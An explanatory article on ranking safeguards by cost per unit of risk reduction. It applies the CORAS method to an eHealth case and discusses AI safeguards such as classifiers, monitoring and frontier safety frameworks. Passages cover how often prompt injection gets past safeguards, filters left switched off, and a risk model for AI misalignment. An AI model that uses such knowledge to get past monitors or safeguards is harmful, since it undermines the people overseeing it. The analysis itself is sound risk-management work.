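# Ranking AI safeguards by cost per unit of risk reduction, and whether the effect estimates can be trusted

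## What it means to rank safeguards by cost and risk reduction

Ranking safeguards by cost and risk reduction is a way to decide which ones to pay for when the budget can't cover them all. An analyst estimates how much expected loss each safeguard would prevent, divides its price by that amount, and starts with the safeguard that costs least per unit of loss prevented. Security risk analysts use similar methods for ordinary computer systems. Tran, Solhaug and Stølen, for instance, published a procedure and demonstrated it on an eHealth service. Companies that run AI systems such as chat assistants and coding agents also have to choose among safeguards that cost money and prevent some harm.

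### Risk, effect and cost

In this kind of analysis, risk is how often an unwanted event happens multiplied by the loss each time. Suppose a company sells access to a chat assistant, and fraudsters use it to prepare scams. The scams succeed 20 times a year, and each success costs the victims $50,000 on average.

Risk = 20 events a year × $50,000 = $1,000,000 a year

A safeguard is any measure that lowers the frequency or the consequence. Security writers usually call it a "countermeasure" or "treatment", and AI developers call it a "mitigation". *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) defines a mitigation as "an action that reduces the likelihood or impact of a risk". The effect of a safeguard is the fraction, from 0 to 1, by which it cuts the frequency or the consequence. If the invented company installs a filter with an effect of 0.6 on frequency, the frequency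 falls by 60%.

New frequency = 20 × (1 − 0.6) = 8 events a year

Whatever expected loss remains with the safeguard in place is the residual risk.

Residual risk = 8 × $50,000 = $400,000 a year

Safety engineers attach a decision to this figure. As *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) explains, somebody must own the residual risk, and the owner either accepts it or spends more to reduce it. The last quantity puts a price on that spending. If the filter costs $150,000 a year, then:

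Cost per unit of risk reduction = $150,000 ÷ ($1,000,000 − $400,000) = $0.25 per dollar of risk removed

The same arithmetic for two more safeguards gives the invented company a ranking.

| Safeguard (all figures invented) | Cost a year | Effect | Risk removed a year | Cost per dollar of risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access controls | $60,000 | 0.3 on frequency | $300,000 | $0.20 |
| Output classifier | $150,000 | 0.6 on frequency | $600,000 | $0.25 |
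| Monitoring | $200,000 | 0.5 on consequence | $500,000 | $0.40 |

Each row shows the effect of one safeguard used alone. The reductions add up to $1.4 million, which is more than the company's initial risk. The company couldn't achieve all of them together, because a second safeguard can only reduce the risk that remains after the first. An analyst could also count expected incidents instead of dollars, as long as every safeguard on the list acts on the same kind of incident.

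### Access controls, output classifiers and monitoring

The three safeguards in the table act at different moments: before someone uses the system, while it answers, and afterwards.

Access controls determine who may use a system and which of its capabilities they can use. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop the most capable AI models, lists identity checks, tiers of access and staged release, where a small vetted group gets a new model before the public. Access controls can also loosen restrictions for people with a good reason. For example, a developer might verify that someone is a medical researcher and then let the model discuss pathogens with them more freely. These controls cost money and inconvenience honest users, who have to prove who they are and give up some privacy.

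An output classifier is a second model that checks what the first one produces and blocks harmful answers. Many developers have it check the user's request too. The cheapest way to set one up is to instruct an ordinary language model to judge each text, but every judgement then uses computing power and delays the reply. Developers can instead train a classifier for the purpose, such as Meta's Llama Guard 4, which has 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), or Google's ShieldGemma, which comes in sizes from 2 to 27 billion. Such models take longer to build but usually cost less to run. A probe, a very simple classifier that uses the first model's internal activity instead of its text, is cheaper still, but developers generally have to retrain it for each new model version. With any of these classifiers, a stricter setting blocks more harmful answers but also more harmless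 ones, which may include answers to ordinary medical questions.

Monitoring means reviewing how people use the system and responding to misuse by ending a session, banning an account or, in severe cases, calling the police. Automated tools usually do the first sorting, and people review the difficult cases. On Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, authorised employees assess content when the automated classification is not confident enough. Human reviewers are harder to fool than software in ambiguous cases, at least for now, according to the Frontier Model Forum, but they are slow and may end up reading private conversations. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026*, the company disrupted malicious operations in seven areas between December 2025 and August 2026, including scams, cyberattacks, surveillance and biological misuse, and used what it learned to strengthen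 its other safeguards. A count of disrupted operations is not enough to estimate the effect of monitoring, which also depends on how many operations went unnoticed and how much damage the disrupted ones had already done.

### Why a ranking is useful

Saeri and colleagues extracted 831 distinct measures against AI risks from 13 documents, 203 of them from a single publication by the US standards institute NIST. Many are organisational, such as protection for whistleblowers, and would never come out of the same budget as a classifier. Even so, a company that runs an AI product has far more options than it can adopt.

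A full account of a safeguard's cost has to include reviewers' time and lost users as well as the computing bill. Reviewers' time is limited, as budgets are, and an hour spent on one flagged conversation can't be spent on another. Each identity check, delay and mistaken refusal also pushes some users towards a competitor, possibly one with weaker safeguards.

The usual advice in the field is to layer several safeguards so that one catches what another misses, a principle known as defence-in-depth. This is sensible, but the invented company cannot use it to decide whether to spend its next $100,000 on a stricter classifier or on two more reviewers.

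### How developers choose now

Most of the large developers make these choices through a frontier safety framework, a public document describing how a company will handle severe risks from its most capable models. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). The Frontier Model Forum describes a typical procedure with two stages. The developer first tests whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, such as whether it could substantially help someone make a biological weapon. If it has, the developer applies safeguards, evaluates them, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

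In the 2025 versions of these frameworks, Anthropic required models that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse to meet its "ASL-3" standards for deployment, security or both. OpenAI required safeguards once a model reached "High" capability, meaning it could amplify existing routes to severe harm. xAI and Magic, a smaller developer, set numerical thresholds, but the numbers were scores on capability benchmarks.

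A capability threshold reflects only what a model can do, but risk also depends on how many people try to misuse the model, how many of them succeed, and how much damage follows. A developer that switches on the required classifier when its model crosses a threshold has kept its commitment, but it can't tell from this whether the classifier removed a tenth of the risk or nine tenths. Without that figure, it can't calculate the cost per unit of risk reduction. Bengio and colleagues note that the frameworks typically contain no explicit quantitative risk thresholds, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power.

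*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation SaferAI, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from other high-risk industries. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. One group of criteria asked whether the company had defined its risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm. All twelve scored below 25% on this group. The paper argues that a developer should pair each threshold for danger with a threshold for how well its safeguards work, and should justify the pair with a model showing that residual risk stays within the tolerance. This would supply much of the information a ranking needs. The scores rest on the researchers' judgement and cover only published commitments, so a company could measure more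 than it publishes.

There is still a decent case for thresholds. A developer can test a model's capabilities before release, but must largely guess how many would-be attackers there are and how persistent they will be. A rule based on measured capabilities may therefore work better than one based on a made-up probability, although it cannot be used to compare two safeguards.

Anthropic has since moved partway from assessing capability to assessing risk. Its *Risk Report* (February 2026) considers all its models together with their safeguards and gives an overall verbal rating for each of four catastrophic risks. It rated the risk that the models help someone produce known chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible", and the risk for novel weapons as low, "with substantial uncertainty". Such ratings are hard to check. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, examined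 the "very low" rating for automated research and concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support it.

The next edition, in August 2026, came closer to arithmetic. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a walk-through on the forum LessWrong, lays out how Anthropic treated misalignment, the danger that a model acts against its developers' intentions. The company broke the risk into parts and wrote each part as a product:

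Risk = probability of occurrence × expected harm if it occurs × fraction of the harm left unmitigated

This is almost the same calculation as for the invented company, and the last factor is one minus the combined effect of the safeguards. But Anthropic rated the factors in words, which can't be multiplied. For kinds of misalignment it already knows about, the probability is "high", the expected harm "low" and the unmitigated fraction "low". For unknown misalignment appearing across a wide range of situations, the probability is "very low" and the unmitigated fraction "somewhat low". In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August edition, the blogger thezvi accepts the factoring as an accounting identity that would be fine "if you could measure these things".

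The overall rating for this risk rose from "very low" to "low" in August. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents, and Anthropic later attributed the change to greater uncertainty after those disclosures. An outsider can't tell whether one step on this scale means twice the risk or a hundred times the risk, or which additional safeguard would bring the rating back down.

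Some research does estimate residual risk numerically. *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (July 2026) presents an academic framework that traces the paths by which an AI agent can fail, gives each path a term for how effective its controls are over a given period, and reports a residual-risk score. The score is enough to compare two designs, but comparing it with a safeguard's price would require converting it into expected losses or incidents. The Frontier Model Forum also says that some developers and outside researchers have begun to model how far safeguards reduce risk below an unprotected baseline. They combine test results with expert estimates of how many attackers there are and how much effort those attackers would make. A ranking would most naturally take its inputs from quantitative risk models like these.

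### What is known about safeguards in real use

Such models need evidence on how well AI risk management works in the real world, which Bengio and colleagues call limited because of a lack of incident reporting and monitoring. They add that developers vary widely in how much they disclose about technical safeguards. Their assessment covers work published before December 2025. In the Second Key Update to the previous edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) also attributed the limited evidence to rapid change in models, safeguards and attack methods, which makes it hard for researchers to test a safeguard under realistic conditions before those conditions change.

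Where the 2026 report assesses individual safeguards, it does so in words that can't be converted into a figure such as 0.6. It describes content filters as "very effective" at reducing accidental harm and misuse, though they need extra computing power and some attacks defeat them. Monitoring users' interactions helps developers cut off malicious users, but some misuse is hard to detect, and enforcement can get in the way of useful safety research.

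The update does contain one number that looks like an effect. Attackers who tried prompt injection (feeding a model inputs designed to get around its safeguards) succeeded about half the time when they had ten attempts. Developers reported these rates themselves, for models they had recently released. If we assume for simplicity that the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, each has about a 7% chance of success. The same safeguards therefore stop about 93% of single attempts but only about half of the attackers who try ten times. Which figure to use as the effect depends on how persistent real attackers are, and a laboratory test can't determine that.

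A safeguard can also perform well in tests but not be running in actual use. In May 2025, Anthropic first deployed models with blocking classifiers meant to stop the models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported from the August 2026 disclosures that the classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations until April 2026. They had no effect on that traffic for those eleven months, regardless of what red teams (people or programs that try to defeat the safeguards) had measured elsewhere.

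Ranking AI safeguards this way raises two questions. The first is whether a procedure from ordinary security analysis works for AI systems, when attackers adapt and each new model behaves differently from the last. The second is whether the effect estimates are accurate enough to use, because an error in one of them can change the ranking. If the invented company's classifier has an effect of 0.3 instead of 0.6, it removes $300,000 of risk a year for the same $150,000. Its cost per dollar of risk removed doubles to $0.50, and it drops from second place to last.

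## How an annotated risk model computes the effect of safeguards

The three reductions in the invented company's table add up to more than its whole risk, so an analyst needs another way to work out the safeguards' combined effect. *An Approach to Select Cost-Effective Risk Countermeasures Exemplified in CORAS* (Tran, Solhaug and Stølen, 2013) describes a procedure with three steps. First, the analyst adds the possible safeguards, with their costs and effects, to an existing model of how harm comes about. Then the analyst computes how much risk would remain under every combination of safeguards. Finally, the analyst compares the combinations by overall cost and recommends one. The procedure starts after an ordinary risk assessment, so the organisation should already know its main risks, have estimated how often each occurs, and have decided how much risk it will accept.

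### The risk graph

The starting model is a risk graph, a diagram of points connected by arrows. Each point, or vertex, represents a type of event, such as a network connection going down. It has a frequency and, if the event is harmful in itself, a consequence. An arrow from one event to another means the first may lead to the second, and the number on the arrow is the average number of times the second follows each occurrence of the first. This number is normally a probability between 0 and 1, but Tran and colleagues also allow larger numbers because one event can set off several others. Stølen, in *The CORAS Method*, describes a computer worm that infects a machine and sends infected mail to all its contacts, so a single infection could lead to dozens more.

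Many older kinds of diagram are also risk graphs. Fault trees work backwards from a failure to its causes, event trees work forwards from a first mishap, and attack trees break an attacker's goal into smaller steps. An analyst who already has one of these can use it as the input. In *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling*, Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer (2013) counted more than 30 graph-based methods for modelling attacks and defences, most of which extend a 1991 design that closely resembles a fault tree.

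Tran and colleagues demonstrate their procedure in CORAS, which combines a method for security risk analysis with a diagram language and a drawing tool. The method has eight steps, most of which involve meetings or workshops with the customer. According to the CORAS project's guide, safeguards come up only in the eighth step.

The example is a service that monitors patients remotely. Patients wear sensors that send readings to a handheld device, such as a phone, which forwards them to servers that update the patients' health records. The example is based on a risk analysis of a real prototype. A team of five carried out that analysis over ten weeks, with six workshops (Omerovic, Kofod-Petersen and colleagues, 2012, *Report on ESUMS Risk Analysis*).

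CORAS has a separate symbol for each element of a risk. For example, a threat (network failure) exploits a vulnerability (an unstable connection) to initiate a threat scenario (the connection goes down). That scenario leads to another (the transmission of data stops), which leads to an unwanted incident (loss of monitored data). The incident harms an asset (the monitoring service). In a second branch, hardware failures make the handheld device go down, which also stops the transmission.

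### The four annotations

In the first step, the analyst adds four kinds of information to this diagram.

| Annotation | What the analyst records | Example from the eHealth case |
|---|---|---|
| Countermeasure | The safeguard itself, as a new box | A redundant network connection |
| Expenditure | Its total cost over the period, including maintenance | $5,000 over ten years |
| Effects relation | An arrow from the safeguard to an event, with one fraction for frequency and one for consequence | Cuts the frequency of the connection going down by 0.7 |
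| Dependency relation | An arrow from one safeguard to another's effect, with the fractions by which that effect shrinks | Guaranteed service quality shrinks the redundant connection's effect by 0.3 |

The guaranteed service quality in the last row is a second safeguard, a contract in which the network provider promises a sufficiently reliable connection. It costs $15,000 over ten years and also has an effect of 0.7. The dependency of 0.3 reflects that a backup connection is less useful when the main one rarely fails.

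Each effect is attached to an arrow, so one safeguard can have several effects. A second handheld device costs $2,500 and cuts the frequency of the handheld going down by 0.7, but the frequency of the handheld failing to connect to the sensors by only 0.5. A safeguard can also change both frequency and consequence. Another risk in the case is that somebody else wears the patient's sensors and the wrong readings enter the record. Biometric authentication reduces the frequency of this loss of integrity by 0.8 and its cost by 0.6, from $5,000 to $2,000 each time.

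Tran and colleagues define the dependency exactly in an appendix. If a safeguard has effect e when used alone and e′ when a second safeguard is already in place, the dependency is:

d = 1 − e′ ÷ e

The redundant connection has an effect of 0.7 alone and 0.49 alongside guaranteed service quality. The dependency is therefore 1 − 0.49 ÷ 0.7 = 0.3.

### Four rules for calculating

Four rules carry frequencies through the diagram from the first causes to the final harm.

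| Rule | Formula |
|---|---|
| Leads-to: one event leads to another with ratio r | f × r |
| Separate events: two events both count towards a third | f₁ + f₂ |
| Effect: a safeguard acts on an event | f × (1 − e) |
| Dependency: another safeguard is already in place | replace e by e × (1 − d) |

The leads-to rule gives the number of second events that result from the first. This is the total number of second events only if they have no other cause. *Security Risk Assessment III* (Stølen, 2020) describes the number as a minimum when there are other causes.

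The frequencies of two events can be added only if no occurrence of one also counts as an occurrence of the other. In the eHealth case, network failures stop the transmission 24 times in ten years and handheld failures stop it 9 times. If the analyst has counted some interruptions under both headings, the true total is lower than 33. Stølen's rule is that the total is at least the larger of the two numbers and at most their sum, which here means between 24 and 33 interruptions. The diagram alone would not narrow this range.

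The two kinds of failure don't have to be statistically independent, though. Even if networks and phones both fail more often in heat waves, the ten-year totals still add up correctly as long as nobody counts an interruption twice. This is one advantage of working with frequencies. As Kordy and colleagues explain, calculating probabilities on an attack tree takes either an extra assumption, such as the independence of all the elementary events, or a more elaborate method. The original CORAS rule for probabilities also had such a requirement, which Tran and colleagues were able to drop.

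The effect rule settles the problem with the invented company. Its access controls and output classifier both act on the frequency of scams, and its monitoring acts on the loss from each one. If we assume that there are no dependencies:

Frequency = 20 × (1 − 0.3) × (1 − 0.6) = 5.6 scams a year

Consequence = $50,000 × (1 − 0.5) = $25,000

Residual risk = 5.6 × $25,000 = $140,000 a year

Together the three safeguards remove $860,000 a year.

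### Following the data loss through the diagram

Without any safeguards, the network connection goes down 30 times in ten years, and each failure has a 0.8 chance of stopping the transmission. The handheld goes down 10 times, and each failure has a 0.9 chance of stopping the transmission. Each interruption has a 0.8 chance of causing data loss.

Interruptions = 30 × 0.8 + 10 × 0.9 = 33

Data losses = 33 × 0.8 = 26.4 in ten years

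Now suppose the service adopts the redundant connection, the guaranteed service quality and the second handheld. The analyst deals with the dependency first.

Redundant connection's effect = 0.7 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.49

Connection down, with the redundant connection = 30 × (1 − 0.49) = 15.3

Connection down, with service quality as well = 15.3 × (1 − 0.7) = 4.59

Handheld down = 10 × (1 − 0.7) = 3

Interruptions = 4.59 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.9 = 6.37

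Data losses = 6.37 × 0.8 = 5.10 in ten years

Tran and colleagues round 15.3 to 15, which changes 4.59 to 4.5 and shifts the final answer by about 1%, to 5.04.

The second step repeats this calculation for every combination of the safeguards that affect the risk. Three safeguards give eight combinations, which Tran and colleagues label S0 to S7.

| State | Safeguards in place | Connection down | Handheld down | Data losses in ten years | Without rounding |
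|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S0 | None | 30 | 10 | 26.4 | 26.4 |
| S1 | Second handheld | 30 | 3 | 21.36 | 21.36 |
| S2 | Redundant connection | 9 | 10 | 12.96 | 12.96 |
| S3 | Redundant connection, second handheld | 9 | 3 | 7.92 | 7.92 |
| S4 | Service quality | 9 | 10 | 12.96 | 12.96 |
| S5 | Service quality, second handheld | 9 | 3 | 7.92 | 7.92 |
| S6 | Service quality, redundant connection | 4.5 | 10 | 10.08 | 10.14 |
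| S7 | All three | 4.5 | 3 | 5.04 | 5.10 |

Each loss costs $5,000 in all eight states because none of these safeguards changes the size of a loss. The ten-year risk falls from $132,000 to $25,200.

The second handheld sits on its own branch of the diagram, so it prevents 5.04 losses whatever else is in place. (The number left in S7 is the same by coincidence.) The two network safeguards share a branch, so their effects depend on the order of purchase. Service quality prevents 13.44 losses if the service buys it first, but only 2.88 if the redundant connection is already in place.

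The dependency accounts for little of this drop, so an analyst who left it out would make only a modest error here. Even with a dependency of zero, service quality would prevent only about 4 losses if bought second, because the redundant connection already handles most of the failures. Neither network safeguard can prevent the 7.2 losses that start with the handheld.

The step ends with a decision diagram for each risk, which plots each combination of safeguards as a point, with frequency on the horizontal axis and consequence on the vertical axis. A boundary separates acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. The data-loss points all have a consequence of $5,000, so they lie on one horizontal line. The points for loss of integrity vary in both frequency and consequence. Without safeguards, someone other than the patient wears the sensors 40 times in ten years, and 90% of these cases damage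 the record, at $5,000 each. The service could ask patients to sign a contract on conditions of use, which has an effect of 0.5, and add biometric authentication, which reduces the contract's effect by 0.2.

Loss of integrity = 40 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.8) × 0.9 × (1 − 0.8) = 4.32 in ten years

The frequency falls from 36 to 4.32 and the consequence from $5,000 to $2,000, so the risk drops from $180,000 to $8,640. Choosing among such points still requires knowing what the safeguards cost and considering all the risks together, which happens in the third step.

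### What the formalism assumes

Tran and colleagues explicitly assume that the eHealth diagram records all the risks. Suppose it omits server faults (an invented example) that cause another 10 interruptions in ten years. Data losses would rise from 26.4 to 34.4 without safeguards, and from 5.04 to 13.04 with all three. The safeguards would prevent 62% of losses instead of 81%, but the number prevented would still be 21.36, so their cost per loss prevented would not change. A missing cause of this kind distorts the decision about whether the remaining risk is acceptable more than it distorts the ranking.

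The formalism also assumes that safeguards never make things worse. An effect has to lie between 0 and 1, so a safeguard can't raise a frequency, and a separate condition prevents it from raising a consequence. Real changes to a system often reduce some risks while increasing others. *Security Risk Assessment III* (Stølen, 2019) gives an example from European air traffic control, where controllers get a tool for sequencing arrivals and aircraft begin to broadcast their positions. The likelihood of sequencing delays falls from "possible" to "unlikely". But outsiders can listen to the broadcasts, which creates a new risk of leaking critical position data, rare but with major consequences.

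An analyst must draw new events and arrows to represent such a side effect. In the eHealth case, a biometric check that sometimes locked out the right patient would need its own path to "data acquisition is suspended", and that path should exist only in the combinations that include the check. In *Security risk analysis of system changes*, Refsdal, Solhaug and Stølen give a formal basis for diagrams that show a system before and after a change, which is closer to what such a side effect requires.

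The third assumption is that dependencies can weaken a safeguard's effect but never strengthen it. If two safeguards each stop a different half of all attacks, the second stops half of the attacks when used alone but all of those that get past the first. Its effect rises from 0.5 to 1, so the formula gives a dependency of 1 − 1 ÷ 0.5 = −1, which the rules don't allow. The same restriction excludes safeguards that work only when used together.

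A dependency of zero means that the second safeguard stops the same share of the events that get past the first as it would stop of all events, so the two can still stop many of the same events. With effects of 0.7 each and no dependency, the two network safeguards would overlap on 14.7 of the 30 failures. A dependency of 0.3 raises this overlap to about 16.6. An analyst who enters zero because "these two catch different things" therefore underestimates their combined effect.

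### How many numbers the analyst must supply

A dependency describes a pair of safeguards, but in principle a safeguard's effect could differ for every set of other safeguards already in place. With n safeguards, each has 2ⁿ⁻¹ such sets.

Full conditional effects = n × 2ⁿ⁻¹

Three safeguards need 12 numbers and ten need 5,120. Many of these are redundant, because the remaining frequency can't depend on the order in which the analyst adds the safeguards. The remaining frequency for each non-empty set of safeguards would be enough, but for ten safeguards that is still 1,023 numbers, more than any workshop could judge carefully.

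The annotated model needs one effect for each safeguard and at most one dependency in each direction for each pair.

Pairwise annotation = n + n × (n − 1) = n²

For ten safeguards, this requires at most 100 numbers for the frequency of a single event. Including effects on consequences can double that count, and a safeguard that acts on several events needs a separate effect for each.

The count of 100 is higher than necessary, because the two directions of a dependency describe the same overlap. In the network example, both directions must be 0.3. For the contract and the biometric check, a dependency of 0.2 in one direction implies 0.05 in the other. The analyst needs only one arrow for each pair, which makes 55 numbers in all for ten safeguards. Applying both arrows would count the overlap twice, and the network connection would appear to go down 7.8 times in ten years instead of 4.59.

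A computer can work through all 1,024 combinations of ten safeguards almost instantly, but a full catalogue of security controls is harder. *A Scalable Game-Theoretic Approach for Selecting Security Controls from Standardized Catalogues* (2025) considers a case with 39 optional controls, which have 2³⁹ (about 550 billion) combinations, and concludes that listing them all is not feasible. The analyst would run out of people willing to estimate effects long before the number of combinations became too large to compute.

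People who build Bayesian networks (graphs of causes and effects with a table of probabilities for each event) have the same difficulty and use a similar shortcut. If an event has n possible causes, each either present or absent, the full table needs 2ⁿ numbers. A formula called noisy-OR needs only n because it assumes that each cause can produce the event independently of the others. *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network* (2013) compares noisy-OR with full tables in a model of apple tree diseases. An expert had originally assessed all eight combinations of the three possible causes of late-season growth. Noisy-OR, with one extra number for causes outside the model, gave almost the same table. For another event, an extended version of noisy-OR gave very similar results with 5 numbers instead of 18.

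This is encouraging, but the evidence is about apple trees, not AI safeguards. *Generating Conditional Probabilities for Bayesian Networks* argues that all such formulas assume causes act without synergy, and that this assumption seldom holds in the networks it considers. Pairwise annotation is less restrictive than noisy-OR because it allows two safeguards to interfere with each other, but it omits interactions that occur only among three or more.

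Suppose a service faces 100 attacks a year, 25 of each of four kinds, and can choose from three safeguards.

| Safeguard (invented) | Kind 1 | Kind 2 | Kind 3 | Kind 4 | Attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Stops | Stops | – | – | 50 |
| B | Stops | – | Stops | – | 50 |
| C | – | Stops | Stops | – | 50 |

Each safeguard has an effect of 0.5. Any two together let 25 attacks through, which is exactly 100 × 0.5 × 0.5, so the dependency between each pair is zero. Even if an analyst had tested each safeguard and each pair perfectly, the model would predict that adding the third safeguard halves the remaining attacks to 12.5. In fact, 25 still get through, because none of the three safeguards stops the fourth kind of attack.

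The restriction comes more from the diagram than from the mathematics. In the formal rules, every effect and every dependency is labeled with the set of safeguards already in place, so a dependency could take a different value for each set. The diagram has room for only one number per pair, and in practice the analyst uses that number whatever other safeguards are present.

### Where the numbers come from

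Tran and colleagues prove that their rules are sound, which means that correct inputs lead to correct outputs. But they state that their report "does not focus on how to obtain" the inputs, and they never explain where the effects of 0.7 or the dependency of 0.3 came from. An extension in the appendix accepts intervals instead of single values, but someone still has to decide how wide each interval should be.

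In ordinary CORAS practice, the likelihoods and consequences come from the participants, who are typically the system's users, designers and developers, along with the managers who will make the decision. According to the project's description of the CORAS language, reliable data are often unavailable, and participants have to draw on their own experience to make estimates for incidents that may never have happened. The difficulty remains in more recent work. *Structured but Fragile* (2026), a paper on the use of language models in cybersecurity decisions, calls it infeasible to determine exactly how effective security controls are, and describes the values in its own example as purely illustrative.

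An eHealth provider can get some inputs from its logs, such as how often the connection went down. To estimate the effect of a redundant connection, it also needs the failure frequency with that connection installed. It can't observe this before buying the connection, so it has to rely on a trial or on somebody else's experience. A dependency between two safeguards is even harder to estimate. To measure the 0.3 directly, the provider would need the failure rate with neither safeguard, with each one alone, and with both. At 30 failures in ten years, it would have to run the service for a long time under each of these four arrangements to tell a dependency of 0.3 from one of zero.

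## Choosing a set of safeguards instead of reading down a list

What the eHealth service should buy depends on whether the dependency between the two network safeguards is 0.3 or zero. The analyst chooses the safeguards in the third step of the procedure, which Tran and colleagues call "synergy analysis". The name is misleading, because the rules don't allow safeguards to strengthen each other. In this step, the analyst considers all the risks together and looks for the set of safeguards that makes every risk acceptable at the lowest overall cost.

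### How the third step works

The analyst first uses the decision diagrams to find the sets of safeguards that make every risk acceptable, then works out the overall cost of each set. If no set does this, the analyst must either find new safeguards or relax the definition of an acceptable risk.

Overall cost = residual risk in money, summed over all risks + cost of the safeguards in the set

The analyst recommends the cheapest set if its total cost is acceptable to the customer. Otherwise, the analyst returns to the first step and looks for cheaper or more effective safeguards.

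The eHealth case has six safeguards and three risks, two of which are data loss and loss of integrity. The third arises when the handheld fails to connect to the patient's sensors, which happens 40 times in ten years. About 80% of these failures suspend data acquisition, and each suspension costs $2,500. Adding a second handheld halves the number of failures. A $1,000 software update has an effect of 0.3 alone, but only about 0.2 when combined with the second handheld.

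The analyst has to consider the risks together because one safeguard can reduce more than one of them. The second handheld prevents $25,200 of data loss and, when used alone, also prevents $40,000 of suspended acquisition, so an analyst who counted only data loss would miss most of its value.

Without safeguards, the three risks add up to $392,000 over ten years. Tran and colleagues list eight sets of safeguards that make all three risks acceptable. Every set includes biometric authentication, the second handheld and the redundant connection, so the table shows only what each set adds to these three safeguards.

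| Added to the three common safeguards | Residual risk | Cost of safeguards | Overall cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract, software update | $80,240 | $21,500 | $101,740 |
| Contract, software update, service quality | $65,840 | $36,500 | $102,340 |
| Software update | $86,000 | $18,500 | $104,500 |
| Software update, service quality | $71,600 | $33,500 | $105,100 |
| Contract | $88,240 | $20,500 | $108,740 |
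| Contract, service quality | $73,840 | $35,500 | $109,340 |
| Nothing | $94,000 | $17,500 | $111,500 |
| Service quality | $79,600 | $32,500 | $112,100 |

The selected set leaves a residual risk of $8,640 from integrity loss, $39,600 from data loss and $32,000 from suspended acquisition. Adding guaranteed service quality would lower this risk by another $14,400 but cost $15,000, raising the overall cost by $600.

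The list should have twelve sets. Service quality and the redundant connection each leave 7.92 data losses when combined with the second handheld, so if one pair is acceptable, the other is too. The four missing sets use service quality in place of the redundant connection. Leaving them out doesn't affect the recommendation, because each costs $10,000 more than its counterpart. The acceptability test doesn't affect it either, because the recommended set is the cheapest of all 64 possible sets.

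### Stand-alone and marginal ratios

The analyst does not divide a safeguard's cost by the risk it removes at this step, but the table below adds these ratios for the eHealth case. The stand-alone ratio applies when the service buys only that safeguard, and the marginal ratio applies when it buys that safeguard after all the others in the winning set.

| Safeguard | Cost | Risk removed alone | Stand-alone ratio | Risk removed when added last | Marginal ratio |
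|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | $3,000 | $90,000 | $0.03 | $5,760 | $0.52 |
| Second handheld | $2,500 | $65,200 | $0.04 | $49,200 | $0.05 |
| Software update | $1,000 | $24,000 | $0.04 | $8,000 | $0.13 |
| Biometric authentication | $10,000 | $165,600 | $0.06 | $81,360 | $0.12 |
| Redundant connection | $5,000 | $67,200 | $0.07 | $67,200 | $0.07 |
| Service quality | $15,000 | $67,200 | $0.22 | $14,400 | $1.04 |

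Once the redundant connection and the second handheld are in place, adding service quality costs $1.04 per dollar of risk removed, which is a loss. The stand-alone ratios don't show this. By those ratios all six safeguards look worth buying, even service quality at $0.22 per dollar, so someone reading down the list would have no reason to stop before buying them all.

The contract also drops from first on the stand-alone ratio to fifth of six on the marginal ratio, because biometric authentication already prevents most of the losses the contract would prevent.

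Adding a safeguard lowers the overall cost exactly when its marginal ratio is below $1. But an analyst who only adds safeguards and never removes any can still end up with the wrong set. If the service has already bought the second handheld and service quality, the redundant connection would remove $14,400 of risk for $5,000, so the service adds it and has both network safeguards. Its overall cost would have been lower if it had bought the redundant connection instead of service quality.

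Security analysts often use a return-on-investment index. *Evaluation of complex security scenarios using defense trees and economic indexes* (Bistarelli, Fioravanti and colleagues, 2012) defines it as benefits minus costs, divided by costs. This equals (1 ÷ cost ratio) − 1, so the index ranks safeguards in the same order as the cost ratio. An index computed for each safeguard separately also has the same weakness as the stand-alone ratio. Service quality, for example, has an index of 3.48 alone and −0.04 when added last.

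*Designing an optimal HIV programme for South Africa* (Chiu, Johnson and colleagues, 2017) measured the difference between the two ratios on a real budget by ranking 16 interventions in two ways. The first method compared each intervention with the existing programme. The second added the most cost-effective intervention to the programme, reran a model of the epidemic, and repeated this until no options were left. Excluding interventions that saved money, the cost per year of life saved was on average 437% higher under the second method.

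The order stayed broadly the same, although a few interventions fell a long way, including HIV testing for sex workers. In that study, a stand-alone ranking would have shown reasonably well what to buy first, but it would have been a poor guide to how much each purchase would achieve. Chiu and colleagues note that their step-by-step method doesn't guarantee the best set, because it never removes an intervention it has already chosen.

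With AI safeguards, even the sign of a marginal effect can change. *NRT-Bench* (2026) tested AI agents that operate simulated control rooms for safety-critical plants. Turning on a full stack of guardrails lowered the attack success rate by 16.7 percentage points when the agents ran on GPT-5.4-mini. The same configuration raised it by 9.8 points when they ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. Safeguards can also stop one another from working. *The Price of Safety* (2026) combined four defences for an agent's memory and found that one of them could no longer reach the memory and failed on every question until it was repaired.

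### The dependency that decides the recommendation

With the redundant connection in place, the network connection goes down 9 times in ten years. With no dependency, service quality would prevent 6.3 of these failures. Each failure leads to 0.64 data losses on average, so preventing a failure saves $3,200. A dependency of d reduces the saving in proportion to d.

Saving from service quality = 6.3 × $3,200 × (1 − d) = $20,160 × (1 − d)

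An analyst who ignored the dependency would expect service quality to save $20,160 for a price of $15,000, and would recommend buying it. At the annotated dependency of 0.3, the saving is $14,112, or $14,400 with the rounding that Tran and colleagues use. The recommendation changes once the saving falls below the price, as it does with both of these figures.

Break-even dependency = 1 − $15,000 ÷ $20,160 ≈ 0.256

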